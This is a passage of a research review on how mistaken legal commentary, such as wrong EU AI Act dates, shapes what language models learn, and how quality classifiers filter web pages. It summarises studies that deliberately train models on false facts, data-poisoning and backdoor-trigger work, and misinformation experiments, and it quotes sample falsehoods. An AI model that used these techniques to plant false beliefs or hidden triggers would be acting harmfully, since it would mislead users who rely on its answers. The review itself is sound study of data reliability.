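Whether legal errors differ from one document to another depends on how writers make them. If a writer mistypes an article number or confuses two months, few others will make the same mistake. The Parliament researchers' wrong date for the adoption of the Omnibus is probably a mistake of this kind. But writers who rely on the same briefing will repeat its errors.

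Suppose 30 law-firm notes misreport the delay in the duty to mark AI-generated content. If each author misread the regulation independently, the notes might contain ten different errors, each in about three documents. If all 30 relied on an early summary that applied the delay to every provider, they all repeat the same error. The number of wrong documents is the same, but a model is much more likely to learn the shared error in place of the correct rule than any one of the ten.

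Legal writers can also make the same mistake independently, because few wrong answers about the law are plausible. Two lawyers can both cite the date in the 2024 text, or both describe the Commission's proposal as the final law, without having read each other's work. Outdated and premature statements are therefore coherent errors even when nobody copies them.

A model can learn an error from reworded copies of one text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents that supported a false claim, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. On direct questions about the claim, paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as varied documents. Varied documents were much better at getting the model to use the claim in related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. For legal myths, this suggests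 that reworded client notes can teach a model the wrong rule, while checklists, news stories and FAQs that repeat the error can teach it to apply that rule.

Slocum and colleagues also found direct evidence that consistency across documents matters. They started with vague documents that were partly inconsistent with the false story, and had the AI model Claude revise one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story substantially strengthened the trained model's false belief, as did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

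Copying can also sway a model that reads conflicting documents in its prompt, as it may do after a web search. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models favored government agencies, then newspapers, over private individuals and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against repeated information from social media:

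- When two accounts each supplied the same table, all 13 models switched to the social media version.
- When one account supplied the same table twice, they switched as well, although no new source supported it.
- When a single table named both accounts, the models stayed with the government.

The models responded to repeated text far more than to the number of sources behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. A model that finds one official page and several blog posts copied from one another could likewise favor the posts, although Schuster and colleagues tested short tables and multiple-choice questions rather than legal prose.

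### How a version is written

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects which of two equally common versions of a claim a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. One set appeared only in one style, such as that of a newspaper, and the other only in a different style, such as that of social media. Each set appeared in five biographies with different wording.

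Li and colleagues then trained LLaMA 2 7B, which had already been through pretraining, on all the biographies. To see which version it favored, they used a preference score:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)]

s_A and s_B are short test sentences that state the two versions of a fact, and N is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives version A the higher probability and 0 otherwise, so a score of 50% means no preference. Each fact has only one rival version, so splitting cannot inflate the score as it did in Krestnikov's pairwise tests.

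| Favored text against its rival | All facts | Birth dates | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Good against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |

Newspapers and scientific reports performed about equally well, as did social media and novels. The test sentences were plain, which might have favored plainly written biographies, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with sentences that imitated novels. The newspaper version still beat the novel version in 64.8% of cases.

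Style mattered much more for birth dates than for employers, a difference the averages don't show. Many governance facts are dates too, but the high scores for birth dates may not carry over to legal deadlines, because an invented birthday is an arbitrary detail with no surrounding text to support it.

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models, which Li and colleagues tested with Chinese biographies, scored 57.2% and 60.1%. Spelling had a smaller effect in Pythia, at 53.3%. All these models are now old and small, and the trend within one family does not show how strong the preference is in current models.

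If the effect holds for legal text, it would favor polished misstatements, which are the hardest to notice. A well-written but mistaken article would have an advantage over a forum post in which a specialist gives the correct rule with a few typos. Style would be little help in choosing between two law firms' notes, which look much alike whether they are right or wrong. Li and colleagues did not test anything that reads like a statute. They found that newspaper and scientific-report styles tied, which suggests that official text would have no great advantage over well-written commentary, but a regulation's long sentences and cross-references are unlike either style.

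### Learning which texts agree with the rest

Next-token training does not reward formality in itself, but Li and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data. For example, a birthplace given in a newspaper usually matches other accounts, while one given in a novel often matches none. Under this hypothesis, which they call the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis, a model that sees two conflicting texts gives more weight to the one that shares features with texts that agreed with others elsewhere in the data.

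They tested it with features that could not have had any meaning before the experiment. They had GPT-4 invent two groups of newspaper names, A and B, and began each biography with "According to" and one of the names. For some of the invented people, they added more biographies that named no newspaper. In one version, nine out of ten of these agreed with the group A newspaper and the rest agreed with the group B newspaper.

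The model's preferences were then measured on a different set of people, who each had one biography from each group and no supporting text. A model that had learned only facts about individuals would have had no basis for favoring either group. When the two groups had equal support, the preference score was close to 50%. As support for group A grew, so did the model's preference for group A's claims about the new people. The model had linked the newspapers' names to agreement with the supporting text, and it applied that link to claims that had none.

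The same thing happened when all the biographies cited one invented publication and differed only in the volume number. Volumes below 1,000 belonged to one group and higher volumes to the other, so the model had to learn a numerical boundary instead of a list of names. Developers who add source labels to training text hope to use this kind of learning deliberately.

Li and colleagues also removed the preference for newspaper style. When neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the score returned to about 50%, and when they supported the novels nine to one, the model came to favor the novels. Agreement can therefore create, remove and reverse a preference during later training. This does not prove that agreement created the original preference, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in pretraining.

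Agreement among sources is an imperfect substitute for accuracy, and the difference matters for law. A model could learn a publisher's occasional mistakes more readily because its articles usually match other sources. If most commentators repeat a myth, such as the claim that "limited risk" is a legal category, the few pages that correct it will disagree with the rest. A model could then learn to give less weight to similar pages, even on other subjects where they are right.

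### Later evidence on style

Nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' comparison of styles exactly. In January 2026, Pham and colleagues knew of only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within a model's own knowledge. One was Li and colleagues' paper, and the other was about how uncertain models are about disputable facts. Churina and colleagues wrote their false claims in several styles, from social media posts to academic prose, but did not compare the effects of those styles.

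The closest later test, by Slocum and colleagues, gives little support to the idea that models learn more from sources that look credible. They edited their false documents in four ways:

- They replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known real ones.
- They replaced them with believable invented ones.
- They removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility.
- They replaced technical terms with everyday language.

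The first three changes did not affect how far the model accepted the false claim. Switching to everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, mostly in a test where the model was shown highly technical passages. That edit also made many documents more generic, so the vocabulary itself may not have been the cause.

These results do not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues. All 40,000 of Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the false claim, so credible and less credible sources never disagreed in the training text. In Li and colleagues' experiment they always did, and the two sides were equally common. Style may matter mainly when the sides are about evenly balanced. It would then be important for a disputed point with a handful of pages on each side, and much less important for a myth that thousands of pages support.

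Results from invented people may also overstate what happens with real ones. Pham and colleagues tried to change their models' answers by copying in internal activity from a version trained without conflicts. At one late layer of GPT-2 XL, this changed about 21% of answers about invented people but only 9% of answers about real-world subjects. They were studying where conflicts arise rather than which style of writing prevails, but the gap suggests that models process conflicts about real subjects differently.

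Researchers could test this directly for law with small models. They could invent a country with a few hundred rules, write an official text for each, and add news stories, client notes and forum posts about them. They could then vary how many documents are wrong, whether the errors agree, and which style carries the correct version. Some rules should change partway through, with dated pages from before and after. Neither Krestnikov's experiment nor Li and colleagues' shows what a model learns from a statement that used to be true, because the wrong solutions in Krestnikov's problems were never right and neither version of Li and colleagues' biographies was ever true.

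## How much false text changes an answer, and does correct text undo it?

Krestnikov's models learned both versions of a claim from scratch, but developers also update finished models, which may already give the right answer.

### Rising false shares

Churina and colleagues measured how easily false text displaces a model's correct answer. They took four finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on text that covered only 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal. They varied the share of false text between runs, then tested the models on the facts in several formats, from plain questions to sentences with a gap at the end.

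| False share | False answers, all four models | Average score gap, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | above 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | above 55% | −7.3 |

The score gap is the model's raw score for the first token of the true answer minus its raw score for the first token of the false one, so a negative gap means the model favors the false answer. The highest rate of false answers, about 64%, occurred in the largest model.

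As the false share rose, false answers replaced true ones. Answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models did not become vaguer. Vaguer answers might have warned users that something was wrong.

With equal numbers of true and false documents, at most a third of the answers were false, probably because earlier training still favored the truth. The average score gap was already negative, however. A minority of facts with strongly negative gaps can make the average negative, and the gap did vary widely from fact to fact.

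A model's preference would stay with the true answer through a long stretch of training and then switch to the false one within a short time. When all the text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps. A developer who finds that a model prefers the right answer partway through an update therefore can't assume that it still will at the end.

Churina and colleagues report that concrete, common facts shifted most, while specialized or time-specific ones stayed comparatively stable. This is thin evidence that governance facts, nearly all of which are specialized and tied to a date, would also be stable. The study covers only 52 facts and gives no separate rate of false answers for the stable group. Its time-specific facts are things like the year the First World War ended, which, unlike a law, cannot be amended. A model may also have had only a weak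 preference on specialized facts to begin with, which would leave less room for a large shift.

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents behind each false claim and found that less plausible claims needed more documents for a model to learn them. A wrong start date for an EU regulation is plausible, so their evidence suggests it should be among the easier falsehoods to teach.

Churina and colleagues trained the models in English but also asked some of their questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers in both languages. In English they moved to the false answer, but in Russian they more often gave an answer that matched neither the true nor the false version. Mistaken English commentary on EU law could similarly damage a model's answers in other official languages, producing errors that nobody would recognize from the English web.

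### From a false fact to a wrong decision

A company's lawyer who consults a model usually wants to know whether the company has to act now, which depends partly on the date the Annex III rules start. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a false fact that affects a model's answers to direct questions also affects its answers about decisions that depend on it.

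Eight models were trained on pairs of texts that matched row by row, except that added statements named a country's true capital in one version and a false one in the other, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". The main experiment used 1,000 of these statements for each country tested. The truthful version serves as a control, because any narrow extra training can damage a model, even when the text is true.

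The decision was a guessing game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions without seeing the cards as a set. One question, for example, was whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the answers, so the pick could change only if the answers changed.

| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions | False card picked (true training → false training) | Right card picked (true training → false training) |
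|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight models, the false capital won between 95.8% and 100% of direct comparisons, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from the game's rule, which allows for one wrong answer out of seven. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the false fact had much less effect than in direct comparisons. The smallest model favored the false side on 42.4% of these questions, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

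False training also caused errors that did not match the falsehood. After it, Gemma picked the right card 26.4 points less often but picked the false card only 10.3 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can choose a third city. Similarly, a model that has partly learned an outdated deadline might give compliance advice that matches neither the old law nor the new one, and a reviewer would have little reason to suspect that old commentary caused the error.

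False text can change a model's decisions even when the model answers the direct question correctly. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a right pick to the false one.

False training also changed more answers when the model had to state the false fact before using it. Tian and Rizoiu asked three models trained on false text for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models gave only the answer, it matched the false city once in 231 questions. When they had to name the capital first, the answer matched the false city 63 times. One model correctly gave the Chilean peso for Chile's capital, but when told to name the city first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Assistants that write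 out their reasoning may therefore be more affected by a learned misstatement than ones that answer immediately, although these models were small and the two prompts also differed in wording and length.

### The bushfire arrests

The second half of Tian and Rizoiu's paper is about a real misstatement, which treated legal action over fire-related offences as arrests for arson. In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, the New South Wales police reported that 183 people had faced legal action since November over fire-related offences. Some had only received a caution. The police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts claimed that there had been more than 180 arrests for arson, and one said that "183 arsonists were arrested in one province".

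The posts wrongly attached the larger number to the more serious category and described a range of official acts as arrests for arson. The second mistake resembles calling a presumption in the AI Act a prohibition, because in both cases the writer misreports the effect of a real official decision.

Tian and Rizoiu continued training a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral background text. The posts accounted for 100 passages and 1.76% of the training tokens. After three training runs for each kind of text, they gave the models 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

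| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The three runs on the misleading posts varied, with 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12 each. Briefings were the worst, with the arrest claim in seven of nine. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the known wrong figure, 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a fact-checker who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

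To find out which part of the posts the model learned the story from, Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the passages, changing the number and the legal wording separately. Each row in this table covers 12 answers.

| Passages in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 people, charged | 0 | 5 |
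| 183 people, arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

Models learned the false story from the legal wording alone, even when the correct number appeared beside it. Those trained on the charges wording described people as charged in at least half of their answers, while those trained on the arrest wording never did. This makes curation harder, because software can check numbers against an official register far more easily than it can judge whether "arrested" is a fair word for "charged".

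The models learned only part of the truth from correct text. After training on the corrected posts, they rarely claimed arson arrests, but 18 of their 36 answers gave a wrong number of charges, often 14 instead of 24. Models trained on the misleading posts gave a wrong number in 17 answers, and the neutral models did so in two. The corrected posts apparently led the models to mention charges without teaching them the right number.

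A model can also repeat a false number less often without making fewer of the errors that follow from it. Tian and Rizoiu asked for the number of people charged at two points in training and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100, as a decision-maker with a threshold might. After false training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 at the first point to 3 of 48 at the second, but wrong threshold results rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the early 183s had become 133, which is still above both thresholds. The false training doesn't account for all of these errors, because the neutral models ended with 68 wrong results and the corrected ones with 48. No model gave 24 at the end.

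All of this evidence comes from one small model and one family of claims. It is still the closest thing to a test of a misreported official decision, and the errors came from real posts.

### What correct text repairs

The corrected bushfire models never trained on the false posts, so they show the effect of replacing false text with correct text, but not whether correct text can repair a model already trained on false text. Tian and Rizoiu tested repair using models trained on false capitals. They trained each model further on text that either left out the affected countries or stated their true capitals.

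Leaving the subject out did not help. In one set of runs, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 during the further training. The true statements did much better on direct questions, but their effect on the game depended on how the false training had worked.

In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. Correction appeared complete in direct comparisons, where the models then preferred the true capital 96.4% to 100% of the time. But their accuracy in the game fell from above 80% before correction to 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Models with no false training scored 88.4% after the same correction.

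The models had not returned to the false capitals, which they picked in only 25 of 825 games. But their yes-or-no answers had almost no connection with the facts, since they said yes about half the time whether or not yes was right. Some questions had the same correct answer for the true and the false capital, because the named group included both or neither. The models got only 39.1% of these right, against 86.1% for corrected models with no false training. Tian and Rizoiu don't establish why. The collapse appeared in all three runs, but they found it in one 1.5-billion-parameter model with one kind of fact. Other combinations gave no fair comparison because the truthfully trained models failed the game too.

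Another experiment placed the false statements beside true ones, which is closer to the web, where official text stays online next to commentary. After correction, the preference for the true capital was 98.8%, and game accuracy was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. Some runs did better than the comparison models and others did worse.

The false training still had some effect even in this better case. On a logarithmic scale, the true capital led the false one by 4.5 to 5.1 in the corrected models and by 12.9 to 16.8 in models never trained on the false version. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the models never trained on it did so on 72. If this carries over to legal facts, a user's mistaken premise could more easily draw an old legal error from a corrected model than from one that never learned it.

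Findings by Churina and colleagues may help explain why old and new answers can coexist. In their models, training on false text changed preferences mostly in the last layers, and the true answer often still ranked higher in the layers before them. Copying internal activity from a cleaner version of the model into the altered one restored the true preference in up to 56.8% of cases, so the true answer was evidently still recoverable in many of the models that no longer gave it.

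Correction seems to last when models are asked directly. In one run each with a Llama and a Gemma model, the false capitals did not return during a further 512,000 tokens of training on other subjects. But ordinary training as a chat assistant may leave a false claim in place. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models from scratch with planted text, some of which made false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas. The models still measurably preferred the false versions after they had been trained to follow instructions and behave safely.

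A reliable text in the prompt can help without retraining. When Tian and Rizoiu gave the bushfire models the correct distinction between charges and other legal action, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers, but three still had the wrong number of charges.

### Count or proportion?

These experiments used far higher concentrations of false text than a developer would expect from the web. Churina and colleagues trained only on their 52 facts, and false statements made up about 35% of the tokens in Tian and Rizoiu's main runs with the smaller Qwen models. A real pretraining set has trillions of tokens, and perhaps a few hundred pages of it discuss a given provision. The bushfire posts were a much smaller dose. In one run with only 25 false passages (0.44% of the tokens), the models still asserted arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers. But even that dose was given all at once to an already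 trained model.

The number of documents needed to teach a finished model a false claim varies greatly between studies. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum and colleagues, gives a range of 2,000 to 10,000. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40 false facts and found a belief rate of 8% with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but only 32% with 500.

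In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a subject closer to governance by continuing the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on Chinese state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favorable than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. They measured favorability, not accuracy, so the result shows that this much real text about institutions can shift a model's answers, but not that it teaches false governance facts.

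Developers pretraining on web-scale data need to know whether the number or the proportion of false documents matters. Churina and colleagues' runs allow a rough comparison. In the run with only false text, at four training examples per step, their 3-billion-parameter model had trained on about 90 false examples per fact by step 1,161. Its average score gap was then −4.8. In the run with a 10% false share, the same model had also trained on about 90 false examples per fact by the end, but with about 780 true ones, and its gap was between +3 and +4, which is the opposite preference. The two runs were at different stages of training, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that correct text about the same claim protects against false text.

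Experiments with full pretraining seem at first to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Roughly the same number of documents was enough across model sizes, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the same held for false facts, the size of the web would give no protection against a small set of bad pages.

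A trigger phrase, however, appears nowhere else in the training text, so no other document contradicts the planted ones. The AI Act's deadlines appear in official texts, client notes and news stories, where correct pages contradict the wrong ones. Souly and colleagues' result may apply better to a legal detail that only a few pages mention, all of them wrong.

Proportion did matter in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text to test how models learn large numbers of facts. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but about 80% of them at 40%. Below the threshold, repetition barely helped. A smaller model still scored near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

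Gu and colleagues explain this by a model's limited capacity, which training fills with whatever reduces the average loss most. Rare facts lose out to very common patterns, however long training lasts. Larger models have lower thresholds, so the 30% figure should not be applied to current models. The explanation also fits Souly and colleagues' result, since one simple reaction to one phrase takes far less capacity than facts about hundreds of thousands of people.

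If the same holds for law, a few pages about an obscure provision may have little effect on what a model learns, whether they are right or wrong. But a model can easily learn a popular simplification like "limited risk" because it appears in so many explainers. The exact rule about which older systems the AI Act covers may appear too rarely for a model to learn it at all.

The share of false text among documents on a subject therefore matters more than its share of the whole collection. Waight and colleagues searched a large public training set and found that text matching state media made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A developer who looked only at the first figure would underestimate the problem.

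The closest evidence on specialized misinformation in pretraining comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation and found that the models trained on it were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful content when the misinformation was about vaccines. This is a small effect from a tiny share of the training data, but the share among pages about vaccines must have been much higher.

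### Errors that general benchmarks miss

A developer who relies on standard benchmarks could easily miss such damage. Churina and colleagues trained models that learned false answers to basic questions, yet in six of the eight settings they tested, they found no significant change on TruthfulQA, which covers other misconceptions.

Tian and Rizoiu showed the same thing with anatomy. They trained a model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and the model gave the wrong location on all 12 of their own tests. They then tested it on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Only six of the 14,042 questions in their version mention the spleen, and the model correctly answered the two about the spleen's location. Its overall score was 0.2 points below that of a model trained on matching truthful text.

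A benchmark with a few hundred law questions would be just as unlikely to include the one deadline or legal category that a model has learned wrongly. To find out whether commentary has changed a model's answer about a particular governance fact, developers have to ask the model about that fact. Judging by the bushfire answers, it would probably help to ask in several ways, including by requesting a short briefing, and to check the legal status in the answer as well as the number.

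## Do quality classifiers remove confident misstatements?

Among documents that address a claim, a quality classifier lowers the share that get it wrong only if it keeps accurate documents at a higher rate than false ones. The best-known classifiers score a page's style and format, which are poor predictors of legal accuracy. Some newer classifiers rate accuracy, but their ratings come from language models that may have learned the law from the same commentary.

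### Comparing pages with a chosen good set

DCLM is a public pretraining dataset of about 3.6 trillion tokens. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a classifier that learns to tell a set of good examples from ordinary web text. The team built and used it in five steps:

1. They collected good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-written instructions and answers for training assistants, and from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) adds that they paired each forum question with its top-voted answers.
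2. They took a random sample of web pages as the contrasting examples.
3. They trained fastText, a small and fast text classifier, to tell the two sets apart by their words and pairs of adjacent words.
4. They used it to give every page in a web crawl a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page belongs to the good set.
5. They kept the top 10% of pages.

Nobody in this procedure marks a page as true or false. Accuracy could affect the outcome only through the choice of examples and the Reddit votes, and voters on a forum for simple explanations may well prefer a neat answer to a correct one full of exceptions.

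*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off for DCLM's quality classifier as about 0.018, so a page can pass with only a 2% estimated chance of belonging to the good set. Passing depends on how the page ranks against other pages.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what determines the ranking. An ideal classifier of this kind, trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary pages, gives page x the score

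s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a page in the good set and in ordinary web text.

Suppose a classifier can recognize only page types. If simple explainers make up 20% of the good set and 2% of the web, they score 20 / (20 + 2), or 0.91. If statutes make up 0.01% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, they score 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or 0.09. Statutes score far lower because people rarely post them on a forum for simple explanations.

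Two copies of a client note that differ only in the start date for the high-risk rules share nearly all their words and word pairs, so their scores will be almost identical. Changing "August 2026" to "December 2027" may move the score slightly, but the direction depends on which words happened to be common in the good set.

### Copying a large model's educational scores

FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of about 1.3 trillion tokens, uses a different design. Its developers asked a large model, Llama 3 70B, to score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, ran it on the whole collection and kept pages that scored at least 3. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the large model's instructions, under which a page collects up to five points.

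| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Some educational content, though it may be superficial, disorganized or mixed with other material |
| Third | Coherent text that suits teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| Fourth | Clear, consistent and focused text, like a textbook chapter, at no more than grade-school level |
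| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material for young pupils, thorough, easy to follow and free of complex content |

None of the five criteria concerns accuracy, though a large model might still mark down a page with an obvious error.

The criteria also favor some documents about law over others. A regulation full of cross-references is unlikely to earn the third point and very unlikely to earn the fourth or fifth. A web page that explains the AI Act's "four risk levels" with a diagram and examples reads like an introductory textbook, so it could easily earn three points even if it wrongly presents "limited risk" as a legal category.

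The small model can also process only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. If a developer scores only the opening of each page, an error further down cannot affect the score.

The two designs also select mostly different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) examined web pages that at least one of the two classifiers rated as high quality. Both classifiers chose only 10% of these pages, while the DCLM classifier alone chose 54.4% and the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone chose 35.4%. A legal page's chances of being selected therefore depend heavily on which classifier a developer uses.

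### The same facts in an encyclopedic style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how far style alone can change a quality classifier's score. They took 100,000 random web pages and had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nemotron-CC.

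| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly passing at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while the main text and table give 6%. In a second test, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions had higher average FineWeb-Edu scores in every area.

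One of the pages was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version, which had a section heading and described what "a user" had done, was no more educational but scored 2.76, up from 0.52.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style. They did not check whether the pages were true, and they meant the rewriting to preserve the content, although they accept that it must have introduced some inaccuracies. Their finding that presentation can move a page across the cut-off carries over to legal text. If a forum user and a law firm make the same mistake about the AI Act, the law firm's version probably has a better chance of reaching the training data. Models may then favor it again during training, since they seem to lean towards formal text when documents conflict.

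The large model's scores are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students per page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

### Filters mainly remove the worst text

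Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a classifier like DCLM's works by finding web pages that resemble the good set, as many developers assume. They trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered with several good sets and with stricter or looser cut-offs. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and how well it predicted the text of the good set.

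Stricter filtering generally improved the science scores. But with most of the good sets, it improved prediction of the good set only up to a point and then made it worse. With two of them, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the good set less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. If filtering worked by finding pages similar to the good set, both results should have improved together.

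The difference comes from how the score is calculated. A page ranks highly if it is likely in the good set and unlikely in ordinary web text. The second condition filters out pages that look like typical web clutter, but it also favors the part of the good set that looks least like it. When Nait Saada and colleagues split one good set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering kept improving prediction of the top group but made prediction of the bottom group much worse.

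The researchers built a large good set from the top 20% of a web collection, trained a second classifier on it, and used that classifier to select the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, while a model trained on the large good set itself scored 50.1%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

Confident misstatements about law are rarely in the text that quality classifiers remove first, such as spam, broken pages and keyword lists. A well-edited article with one wrong date looks nothing like these. Stricter filtering would not necessarily remove it either, because it keeps the pages that look least like spam or broken text.

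Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether classifier scores measure quality more generally. They shuffled the words in some documents to create a collection with a known scale of quality. Training on cleaner text mostly helped models predict the more scrambled text too. They found no such pattern when they ranked pages by classifier score, and suggest that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

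Work on other languages supports the same conclusion. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples and used it to score French pages. Its ranking was similar to that of a classifier trained on French examples, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A model trained on the pages it selected even scored slightly better on average on French tests. The researchers cannot tell whether such classifiers learn something about meaning or only about formatting. Either way, a classifier trained without French examples can hardly have learned which claims about French law are true.

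Turki and colleagues also tried using pages that an earlier classifier had scored in the third quarter of the range as contrasting examples, rather than only random web pages. These pages were typically fluent but not very useful, and using them improved results in French and Spanish. A developer could adapt this method for misstatements by using polished legal notes with known errors. The classifier would probably learn the marks of those particular errors, though, and would need new examples whenever the law changed. One trained in early 2026 on what was then correct would have learned to favor pages with the old high-risk date.

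### Reliable and unreliable outlets can score alike

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) compared quality scores with factual reliability. They rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, a 2020 model, using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated highly factual and 7,700 from outlets they rated low, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085).

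This null result is more informative than most because the sample of articles is so large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used measures the largest gap between two distributions at any score, which is also the largest difference in pass rates that any cut-off could produce. For samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about two percentage points. If a developer's cut-off let through 60% of the articles from reliable outlets, it would have let through at least 58% of those from unreliable ones.

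The ratings apply to whole outlets. Unreliable outlets publish many accurate articles, and reliable ones make mistakes, so the gap between false and accurate articles could be larger than two points. The filter is also out of date, but current classifiers have no obvious advantage, since neither DCLM's examples nor FineWeb-Edu's criteria single out accurate pages.

The same filter also measured the quality of argument poorly. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 12,100 essays from an English exam, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The scores varied far more with which question the student had answered.

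### Calculating the false share after filtering

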